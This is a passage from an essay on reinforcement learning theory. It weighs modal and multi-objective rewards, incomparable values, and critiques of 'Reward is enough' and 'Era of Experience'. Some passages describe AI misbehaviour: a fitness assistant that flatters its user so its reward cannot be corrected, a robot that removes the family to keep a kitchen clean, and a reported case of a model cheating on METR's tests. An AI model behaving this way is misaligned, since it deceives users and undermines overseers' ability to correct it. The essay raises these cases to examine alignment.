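Strict priorities may also be irrational because the lower priorities almost never affect the choice. Every taxi trip carries some risk of a crash, so an owner who gave safety strict priority would keep the taxi in the garage. If she sends it out, she has accepted some risk for the sake of the journey. A strict priority makes more sense for a rule the agent can be sure of keeping, such as never forging a signature. All the options that keep the rule tie, so the agent can use the next priority to choose among them.

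In practice, a large finite penalty may be enough. In a finite environment, a high enough weight on safety makes the same policies optimal as the strict priority does. Skalse and Abate's result still holds, because the weighted reward will rank some of the suboptimal policies wrongly. The designer also has to know the environment to choose a high enough weight.

### What the agent could have done

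An employer might tell a driver always to keep enough fuel to get back to the depot. This requires the driver to be able to return, but not to actually do so. Skalse and Abate call this a modal task because it concerns what is possible as well as what happens. They define a modal reward as one that depends on the state, the action and the rules by which actions change the environment. For example, an agent might get 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the start.

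They prove that every modal reward has an equivalent ordinary reward in any particular environment. The employer can look at a map, list the places from which the driver could not return, and penalise him for entering them. But no single ordinary reward works in all environments, unless the modal reward's reference to possibility makes no real difference. If someone closes a bridge, the driver can no longer return from some places that are not on her list.

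Modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do, conflict with Bowling and colleagues' assumption that goals don't refer to the environment. Two drivers may take the same route and see the same things even though the bridge behind one of them has closed. Only the other driver could have returned, so a task that requires being able to return distinguishes between two identical histories.

Such a goal is rational and, as Skalse and Abate explain, useful for safety. An agent trained in a simulation that underestimates some dangers will be safer in the real world if it avoids both trouble and states that could quickly lead to it. The employer could repair the reward by adding an indicator to the driver's dashboard that shows whether he can still return. But someone would then have to work out what the indicator should show, which requires knowing what the agent was supposed to learn about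 the environment.

An agent can still learn tasks that no Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate cite specialised algorithms for some tasks with several objectives, aversion to risk or modal conditions. They also suggest a general method for any smooth function of several average total rewards. The agent repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that increases the function.

### The case for several rewards

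Vamplew and colleagues wrote "Scalar reward is not enough" in response to Silver and colleagues' "Reward is enough". They accept parts of the original argument, including that maximising a single number could produce learning, imitation and some use of language. But they think an intelligent agent should receive a separate reward for each objective.

One argument for giving an agent separate rewards is flexibility. A reward of 7 for a trip might mean 10 for speed minus 3 for energy, or 7 for speed with no energy used. If the energy penalty doubles, the first trip is worth only 4 and the second is still worth 7. An agent that received separate rewards can recalculate immediately, while one that received only the total has to learn again. This is a good reason to tell the agent about the components, but the designer could include them in its observations and still give it a single reward.

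Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that a single objective can't explain how animals choose, although they grant that evolution optimises only reproductive fitness. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain, and no known brain signal combines them all. One region of the brain may represent values on a common scale, but the relative values vary, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. This variation is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a single reward can also make eating worth more when an animal is hungry. Singh and colleagues' simulated animal received a single reward that depended on whether it was hungry and thirsty.

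Their third reason is safety, because an agent that maximises one number without limit may ignore everything the number leaves out. Separate objectives also make it easier for the agent to explain which trade-off it made and to notice when it faces one that nobody has specified. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, an agent that has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production could stop and ask a person what to do. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge that separate objectives would not guarantee control over a system much more intelligent than people.

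One reply is that the agent must eventually do something, and whatever it does implies a trade-off, so we might as well write the trade-off down as a number. A taxi that takes the back streets, for example, has treated the extra safety as worth the delay.

The reply is right that the agent needs a way to choose, but this need not be a fixed exchange rate. Suppose the owner of a delivery business cares most about whichever of two villages is worse served. If they get 3 and 8 deliveries, she will give up several of the second village's deliveries for one more to the first, and she will do the reverse if they get 8 and 3. We can infer a trade-off from each decision, but the rate depends on which village is worse served. Someone with strict priorities can always reach a decision too, although there may be no way to represent her ordering with a single number. We still need the axioms to get from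 a series of choices to an expected sum of rewards.

### Values that cannot be compared

The reply about trade-offs also assumes that choosing one thing over another shows a preference for it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan question this in "Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning". They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice can be compared at all. Chang observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. The three ask how we could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale.

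Completeness allows someone to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them incomparable. We can tell the two apart by improving one option slightly. Suppose someone has no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law. If she still has no preference, the two careers can't have equal utility. Neither can have a higher utility, because she doesn't prefer either one, so her preferences can't be represented by a single number for each career. They can be represented by two numbers, one for income and one for meaning, if she prefers one career to another only when it is at least as good on both and better on one.

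The usual argument that she is irrational is that a series of trades could leave her worse off. She might exchange the better-paid legal career for music, since she has no preference between them, and later exchange music for the legal career without the extra $100. But she can avoid this loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second exchange. She needs memory, as a risk-averse gambler does, but she doesn't need to compare law with music.

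Completeness therefore seems to be the hardest of the four original axioms to defend as a requirement of rationality. Someone who breaks independence has preferences that conflict in at least some sense, while someone who breaks completeness just has fewer preferences. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan note that the economist Robert Aumann criticised the axiom in 1962 as too demanding.

"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" argues that researchers should stop focusing on environments at the expense of agents and stop treating learning as a search for a final solution. But it says that the third dogma, the reward hypothesis, hardly deserves to be called one.

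A designer with incomplete preferences can still write a reward that agrees with every preference she has and ranks the remaining pairs arbitrarily. By Bowling and colleagues' standard, this reward doesn't express her goal, because it adds preferences she doesn't have. The added preferences may not matter if the agent only has to pick one of two acceptable options, but they matter more if it can use resources to influence which option comes about. If the reward is 5.2 for a career in music and 5.0 for one in law, a careers adviser that maximises it will use resources worth up to 0.2 reward per person to steer people from law into music, although its designer never thought music was better.

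## Whether maximising reward is enough for intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence in general. For example, if a squirrel has to be clever to get enough food, a reward for food might be enough to produce intelligence. A squirrel's aims are simpler than justice or mercy, which perhaps no reward can express.

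### One reward, many abilities

To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them and remember where they are. It also has to mislead other squirrels about its hiding places. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who occasionally inspects the kitchen, would need to tell clean plates from dirty ones and remember where they go. Understanding language would help it predict messes from overheard conversation, and social skill would help it encourage the children to make less mess.

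A designer could train an ability by rewarding it directly, for example by giving a program a point for every grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that abilities arise without direct reward, and that many different rewards would produce them. An agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new machinery or set up a company.

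Unlike Legg and Hutter, who use many environments, Silver and colleagues think one environment and one reward are enough for general intelligence if the environment is as varied as the natural world. An animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, and may also have to cope with an injury, a drought or an invasive species.

McGill University teaches the paper as a thought experiment. The paper's best practical example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, whose only reward comes from the result of the game. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together by maximising that one reward, and discovered new opening sequences.

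The intelligence needed to maximise a reward also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the pebble collector can either pick up 5,000 pebbles a day by hand or spend three years building a quarry, collecting nothing, and then get a million pebbles a day. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, collecting by hand is worth 500,000 and the quarry only about 1,700. With a discount factor of 0.9999, collecting by hand is worth 50 million and the quarry about 9 billion. So with the lower discount factor, the agent maximises its reward by collecting pebbles by hand, however rich its environment is.

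### Needing an ability and acquiring it

Even if the kitchen robot needs language, it may never learn it. Silver and colleagues therefore make two claims. The first, their hypothesis, is that we can understand an agent's abilities as serving its reward, however the agent acquired them. A newborn gazelle, for instance, may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything about lions, using knowledge supplied by evolution.

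"Reward is enough" also conjectures that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would acquire the abilities associated with intelligence in practice. It does not guarantee how quickly this would happen, and it acknowledges that someone could construct environments in which learning fails.

Suppose the robot communicates by typing on 30 keys, and the children tidy up only if it types one particular ten-character request. There are about 590 trillion possible strings of that length. At 1,000 strings a second, random typing would take about 19,000 years on average to produce the request. Typing the request would have earned reward from the first day, but the robot can't learn this from reward until it has typed the request once.

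Silver and colleagues answer that an agent can learn from much more than its reward. It can learn to predict future reward, which lets it learn from its progress before the final result. It can also learn what its actions lead to and use this to plan, or learn by watching others. The robot, for example, might hear a parent make the request and see the children respond.

This makes the conjecture more plausible, but it also changes what "enough" means. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*, 2025), Sutton said that an agent learns its model of the world by acting and seeing what happens, not from reward. Reward is a small but crucial part of what that model has to predict. So reward might be enough as an aim while most of the information the agent learns from comes from elsewhere.

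Sutton's remarks on generalisation also illustrate the difference between needing an ability and acquiring it. Silver and colleagues had argued that an agent in a varied world needs to generalise, because it has to apply old experience to new situations. Sutton told Patel that the field has very few automated methods for making learning carry over well from one situation to another, and that researchers adjust their systems by hand until something works. Patel disagreed, pointing out that language models have progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to solving olympiad problems. Sutton replied that if a problem has only one kind of solution, finding it doesn't show good generalisation. If Sutton is right, current methods of pursuing reward don't reliably teach agents to generalise, even when earning reward requires it.

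### The charge of circularity

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat objects in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the argument is circular. Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and measure success by reward, so saying that intelligence comes from maximising reward amounts to saying that the ability to get reward comes from getting reward. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character who explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

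The charge is fair against the hypothesis in its most general form, but not against its specific claims. For example, we can define memory without mentioning reward. A squirrel has memory if, say, where it digs today depends on where it buried nuts last month. The claim that squirrels need memory to avoid hunger could then be false, as it would be in a forest where nuts lay on the ground all year.

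The hypothesis therefore has content whenever it specifies which abilities an environment requires. But Silver and colleagues mostly list abilities that would plausibly help, without showing that an agent couldn't earn the reward without them. Roitblat is right that this is weak evidence.

He also doubts that every useful ability exists because it is useful. He borrows the example of the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where arches meet, from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. The spandrels are beautifully decorated, but the architect didn't choose the arches to make room for the decoration. Some mental abilities could also be by-products. In that case, pursuing reward might still produce intelligence, but an ability's present usefulness would not explain how it arose.

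### What reward selects from

Roitblat's other main objection is that reward can only select among actions that are already available. A mouse put in a cave won't learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. People gave AlphaZero the rules, the possible moves, a method of searching through them and itself as an opponent. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, or that it couldn't stack the stones in Go.

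A reader of the TechTalks article replied that Silver and colleagues don't assume that brains start as blank slates. They hold that survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms that animals inherit. A more direct reply is that a small set of actions can be enough to make something new. An agent choosing among 30 keys can type any poem or computer program, even though nobody listed that poem or program as an option. Reward alone can't lead the agent quickly to a good sequence, so this objection too is mostly about how long learning takes.

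A board game with known rules lacks many of the difficulties a squirrel faces, so AlphaZero's success at Go is still little evidence about whether maximising reward would be enough in a kitchen. Patel, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, raised the related point that MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, had to be trained separately for each game. Sutton answered that its developers had never set out to build one agent for all the games. He thinks of an agent as living in a single world, in which chess is one of the situations it meets.

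### A clean kitchen without children

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) rejects the claim that a robot that maximises cleanliness must develop all the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. The robot could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, the designer has to impose constraints, and a more capable robot needs more of them. If the family gets a parakeet or has a baby, someone has to check the constraints again. The designer can't leave the robot to learn by trial and error that it shouldn't kill.

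Getting rid of a family would take considerable ability, so the example doesn't show that reward fails to produce intelligence, only that the intelligence may not serve the owner. But Glukhov is right to object to the word "must", because a robot that removes the children never has to learn to persuade them. Even a demanding reward in a rich environment therefore doesn't determine which abilities an agent will acquire.

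A designer could put the constraints into the reward. Glukhov replies that the intelligence of whoever writes them then becomes part of the explanation. Evolution is a partial counterexample, because it gave animals workable rewards without any designer. But it took a very long time, and it did not select animals for usefulness to an owner.

Glukhov also doubts that the pursuit of reward can lead to inventions. Suppose a nerve cell sends the same signal N times to protect it from errors. In his formula, the net benefit is proportional to

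R(N) = −α · f^N − β · N

where f is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission, α is the cost of an error getting through, and β is the cost of sending the signal once. With f = 0.1, α = 100 and β = 1, sending it once gives −11, twice gives −3 and three times gives −3.1, so twice is best. Trial and error can find this number.

Engineers do much better with block codes, which add a short summary to each block of data so that the receiver can detect and often repair mistakes. Glukhov is right that nobody would arrive at a block code by adjusting N. He concludes that no agent trained on a single reward could invent one, but this doesn't follow. An agent that can write programs isn't limited to adjusting N. It could also write a block code, though it might take far too long to find one.

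### Knowledge, imitation and language

Silver and colleagues define knowledge as information inside the agent. Glukhov finds this too loose, because an agent can be full of false beliefs and still do well if its surroundings prevent it from making mistakes. For example, a robot on rails can be wrong about where the walls are and still never hit them. The best reply is that an agent needs true beliefs only where its reward depends on them. False beliefs are more likely to reduce reward in a varied world, but nothing guarantees that an agent will replace a false belief that does no harm.

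Silver and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking agent would learn by imitating others because doing so would get it more reward. A baby has to work out which of its own movements correspond to its mother's, and an observer can also learn from bad examples what to avoid. Glukhov cites research in which most bumblebees could solve a puzzle only after step-by-step training or after watching a skilled bee, and very few solved it alone by trial and error. The result fits the view that imitation serves reward, but it suggests that trial and error alone can be a poor way to learn, even for an insect.

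Language is harder to explain as reward maximisation. Capuchin monkeys sometimes give false alarm calls to scare others away from food, and a reward for food explains this well. Glukhov doubts that reward can also explain literature, philosophy and religion, whose creators may lose more than they gain. He also argues that a typical innovator can expect little or no reward, because most of the benefit goes to other people, and that criminals often persist although other work would earn them more.

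A defender can reply that people's rewards aren't limited to money. The brain computes its own reward and may place a high value on discovery or on belonging to a group. Singh's simulated animals also did better with rewards that differed from evolutionary fitness.

To test the hypothesis that maximising reward is enough for intelligence, we need some way to identify the reward apart from the behaviour. If we infer that a novelist finds writing rewarding just because she writes, we have only fitted a reward to her behaviour, and we could do the same for any behaviour by choosing a suitable utility function. We could instead fix the reward in advance as income or number of children. The hypothesis would then make testable predictions, but some of them look false.

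Brain measurements might provide independent evidence, but McDougle and colleagues found that an arbitrary image can produce reward-like signals once a person has adopted it as a goal. If people's rewards depend on the goals they choose, then reward partly depends on the intelligence it was supposed to explain.

### Designing a learner

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Alexander, who described the Archimedean trap, proposes testing the learning conjecture by asking whether any environment would reward an agent for learning to design reinforcement learning agents. People can design such agents, so an artificial agent with general intelligence should be able to as well. If reinforcement learning can't produce this ability, reward is not enough for at least one kind of human intelligence.

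He describes an environment that might work. In each round, the agent must use exactly k keystrokes, where k varies unpredictably, to write the program for a new agent, along with a proof that the program is an agent. The environment then measures how good the new agent is and gives that number as the reward. If the program or the proof is invalid, the reward is −1.

The rules prevent some obvious problems. The proof excludes programs that never finish, which could stall the measurement forever. The fixed number of keystrokes stops the designer from earning more by writing simple agents quickly. Suppose an agent worth 1 takes ten keystrokes to write and one worth 2 takes a hundred. In 1,000 keystrokes, a designer free to choose how many to use on each agent could earn 100 by writing simple agents but only 20 by writing better ones.

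The environment still needs a way to measure agents, and Legg and Veness's AIQ might provide one. Alexander suggests running good existing agents in the environment to see what they design, though he doubts the results would be dramatic. He also complains that Silver and colleagues never explain how to tell whether an agent is "sufficiently powerful", so it is unclear which agents their conjecture covers.

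A defender might say that no special environment is necessary. A pebble collector that builds better pebble collectors earns more pebbles, so an ordinary reward already favours this skill. Alexander anticipates this reply and answers that a clever agent might earn the reward without designing anything. That is possible, but the same doubt applies to every ability that is supposed to arise indirectly. The kitchen robot, for example, earns its reward without learning to persuade children.

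Another possible reply is that evolution has already passed Alexander's test, since it produced people who design learning agents. He denies that evolution is reinforcement learning. Natural selection doesn't give rewards, and it is unclear what number they would be based on. A mutation might make animals more fertile but also more sensitive to heat. Its carriers could flourish for many generations until a heatwave killed them all, so a reward based on how many children the first carrier had would have been misleading.

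The existence of people shows that natural selection can produce designers of learning agents, but not that an agent could learn to design them from reward in one lifetime. A language model that succeeded at this wouldn't show that either if it had been trained on what people have written about the subject.

### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) discuss how developers should use reward, rather than whether it is enough in principle. They argue that AI systems are running out of human data that can still improve them, and that going far beyond human ability will require data that agents produce by acting. An agent would learn from a continuous stream of experience over months or years, and its rewards would come from the results of its actions.

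"Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls a reward grounded if it depends on the consequences of an action. Suppose an assistant proposes a new cake recipe. If an expert rates the recipe after only reading it, the reward depends on the expert's expectations, so the assistant can't learn that a recipe is better than the expert thinks. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports how it tasted, the reward reflects what happened. Human judgement can therefore be a grounded reward if it comes after the result.

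Silver and Sutton still think a single fixed reward might be enough for broad intelligence, but they acknowledge that it seems unsuitable for an assistant that serves many users. They suggest using a neural network to choose the reward for each goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and step count, and for "help me learn Spanish", it might use exam results. Feedback on how satisfied the user is would adjust the network over time.

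This partly answers Glukhov, because the reward can change when people object to what the agent does. Silver and Sutton hope that human concern would correct an agent that makes paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources, though they say perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects to this part of the proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in broad outline, how to make such agents obey people or care about their welfare. He thinks that repeatedly watching an agent misbehave and adjusting its reward will eventually fail catastrophically.

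The fitness assistant shows why a reward is hard to correct. If its reward counts steps, it might persuade the user to clip the step counter to a dog. The user would probably notice and complain, and the network would adjust the reward. But the network would base that adjustment on the user's reported satisfaction, so an assistant that learned to flatter the user could prevent it. Byrnes's worry doesn't count against the claim that reward produces intelligence, and it matters more if that claim is true.

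*Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts that AI systems need to learn from what actually happens, but objects that the proposal's focus on reward also leaves out learning from others through language. For example, a person can learn that a mushroom is poisonous by reading about it, without having to taste it.

Silver and Sutton could reply that reading is also an experience. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience even though people are part of that experience. But if reading counts, they need to explain why learning from a huge collection of text doesn't count. They seem to think the difference is that an agent in the world can act on what it reads and see whether it was true.

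### Language models and goals

In his interview with Patel, Sutton applied this distinction to language models. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if the model says it. When Patel suggested that the model's goal was to predict the next token, or piece of text, Sutton answered, "That's not a goal." His reason was that a predictor doesn't influence the text it predicts. He added that in ordinary use, nothing shows a model whether its last reply was right, and an unexpected response doesn't change what it has learned. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he similarly called a goal a central part of intelligence.

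This is a reasonable description of a system trained only to predict text, but developers also train language models with rewards. Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics is a special case. A mathematician can calculate the consequences of assumptions, while an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world by observing them.

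Sutton's denial also conflicts with his 2016 suggestion that a system has a goal if an observer finds it useful to think of it as having one. By that standard, at least some language models have goals, since it is useful to describe GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests as an attempt to pass them.

Patel's main argument was that a model that has learned to predict human text gets some answers right, and rewards can then make those answers more frequent. An agent that started by typing at random, like the kitchen robot, would hardly ever produce a right answer to reward.

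Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to the knowledge they put in, and methods that learn from experience then overtake theirs. He cited AlphaZero, which improved on the earlier program AlphaGo by learning without human games. This is strong evidence about Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself and every game has a clear result, but weaker evidence about tasks in which an untrained program may never succeed.

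### Prediction and reward in one system

DeepMind's AlphaProof, Silver and Sutton's main recent example of learning from experience, used both human data and reward. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, using a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton report that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

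The system therefore generated about 99.9% of these proofs itself, but we can't conclude that 99.9% of its ability came from reward. The human proofs may have made its first successes possible. To find out, researchers would have to train the same system without the human proofs, and again without reinforcement learning, and compare the results. Silver and Sutton don't report such a comparison.

They also quote DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which reported that its model developed advanced ways of solving problems when given the right incentives, without being taught how. That model had already learned to predict a vast amount of text before its reward training. The result shows that developers can improve such a model's reasoning without showing it how to reason during reward training, but not that the model could have learned to reason without the text.

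Comparing a model before and after reward training is informative, but the result depends on how many attempts the model gets. Suppose it solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts before training and 80% afterwards, which makes it 160 times as likely to succeed on a single attempt. With 1,000 attempts and a program that recognises correct answers, the original model would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one correct answer, so training would have made an existing ability reliable. If the original model had failed in all of ten million attempts, there would be a better case that training had produced a new ability.

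Even a careful comparison might not show how much each kind of training contributed. If a model scores 0% with either kind alone and 80% with both, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of its ability came from each. The order also matters, because the second stage starts from the model the first produced.

Such results are also only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. Even if prediction alone produced a highly capable agent, reward might also be enough, since there can be more than one way to produce intelligence. Silver and colleagues expected imitation to be limited. They doubted, for example, that a record of squirrels collecting nuts would teach a machine how to build a nut harvester. A model that went beyond its human examples without reward training would be evidence against their view of imitation, but not against the claim that reward is enough.

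Conversely, the success of models trained with both methods doesn't show that reward alone is enough. A better test would be to place an agent with no human data in a world much richer than a board game and see what it learned by pursuing one simple reward. The experimenters would have to decide what that world could contain. Silver and colleagues allow an agent's environment to include teachers and libraries. An agent could then read the same books that language models learn from, but it would first have to discover that reading helps it gain reward.
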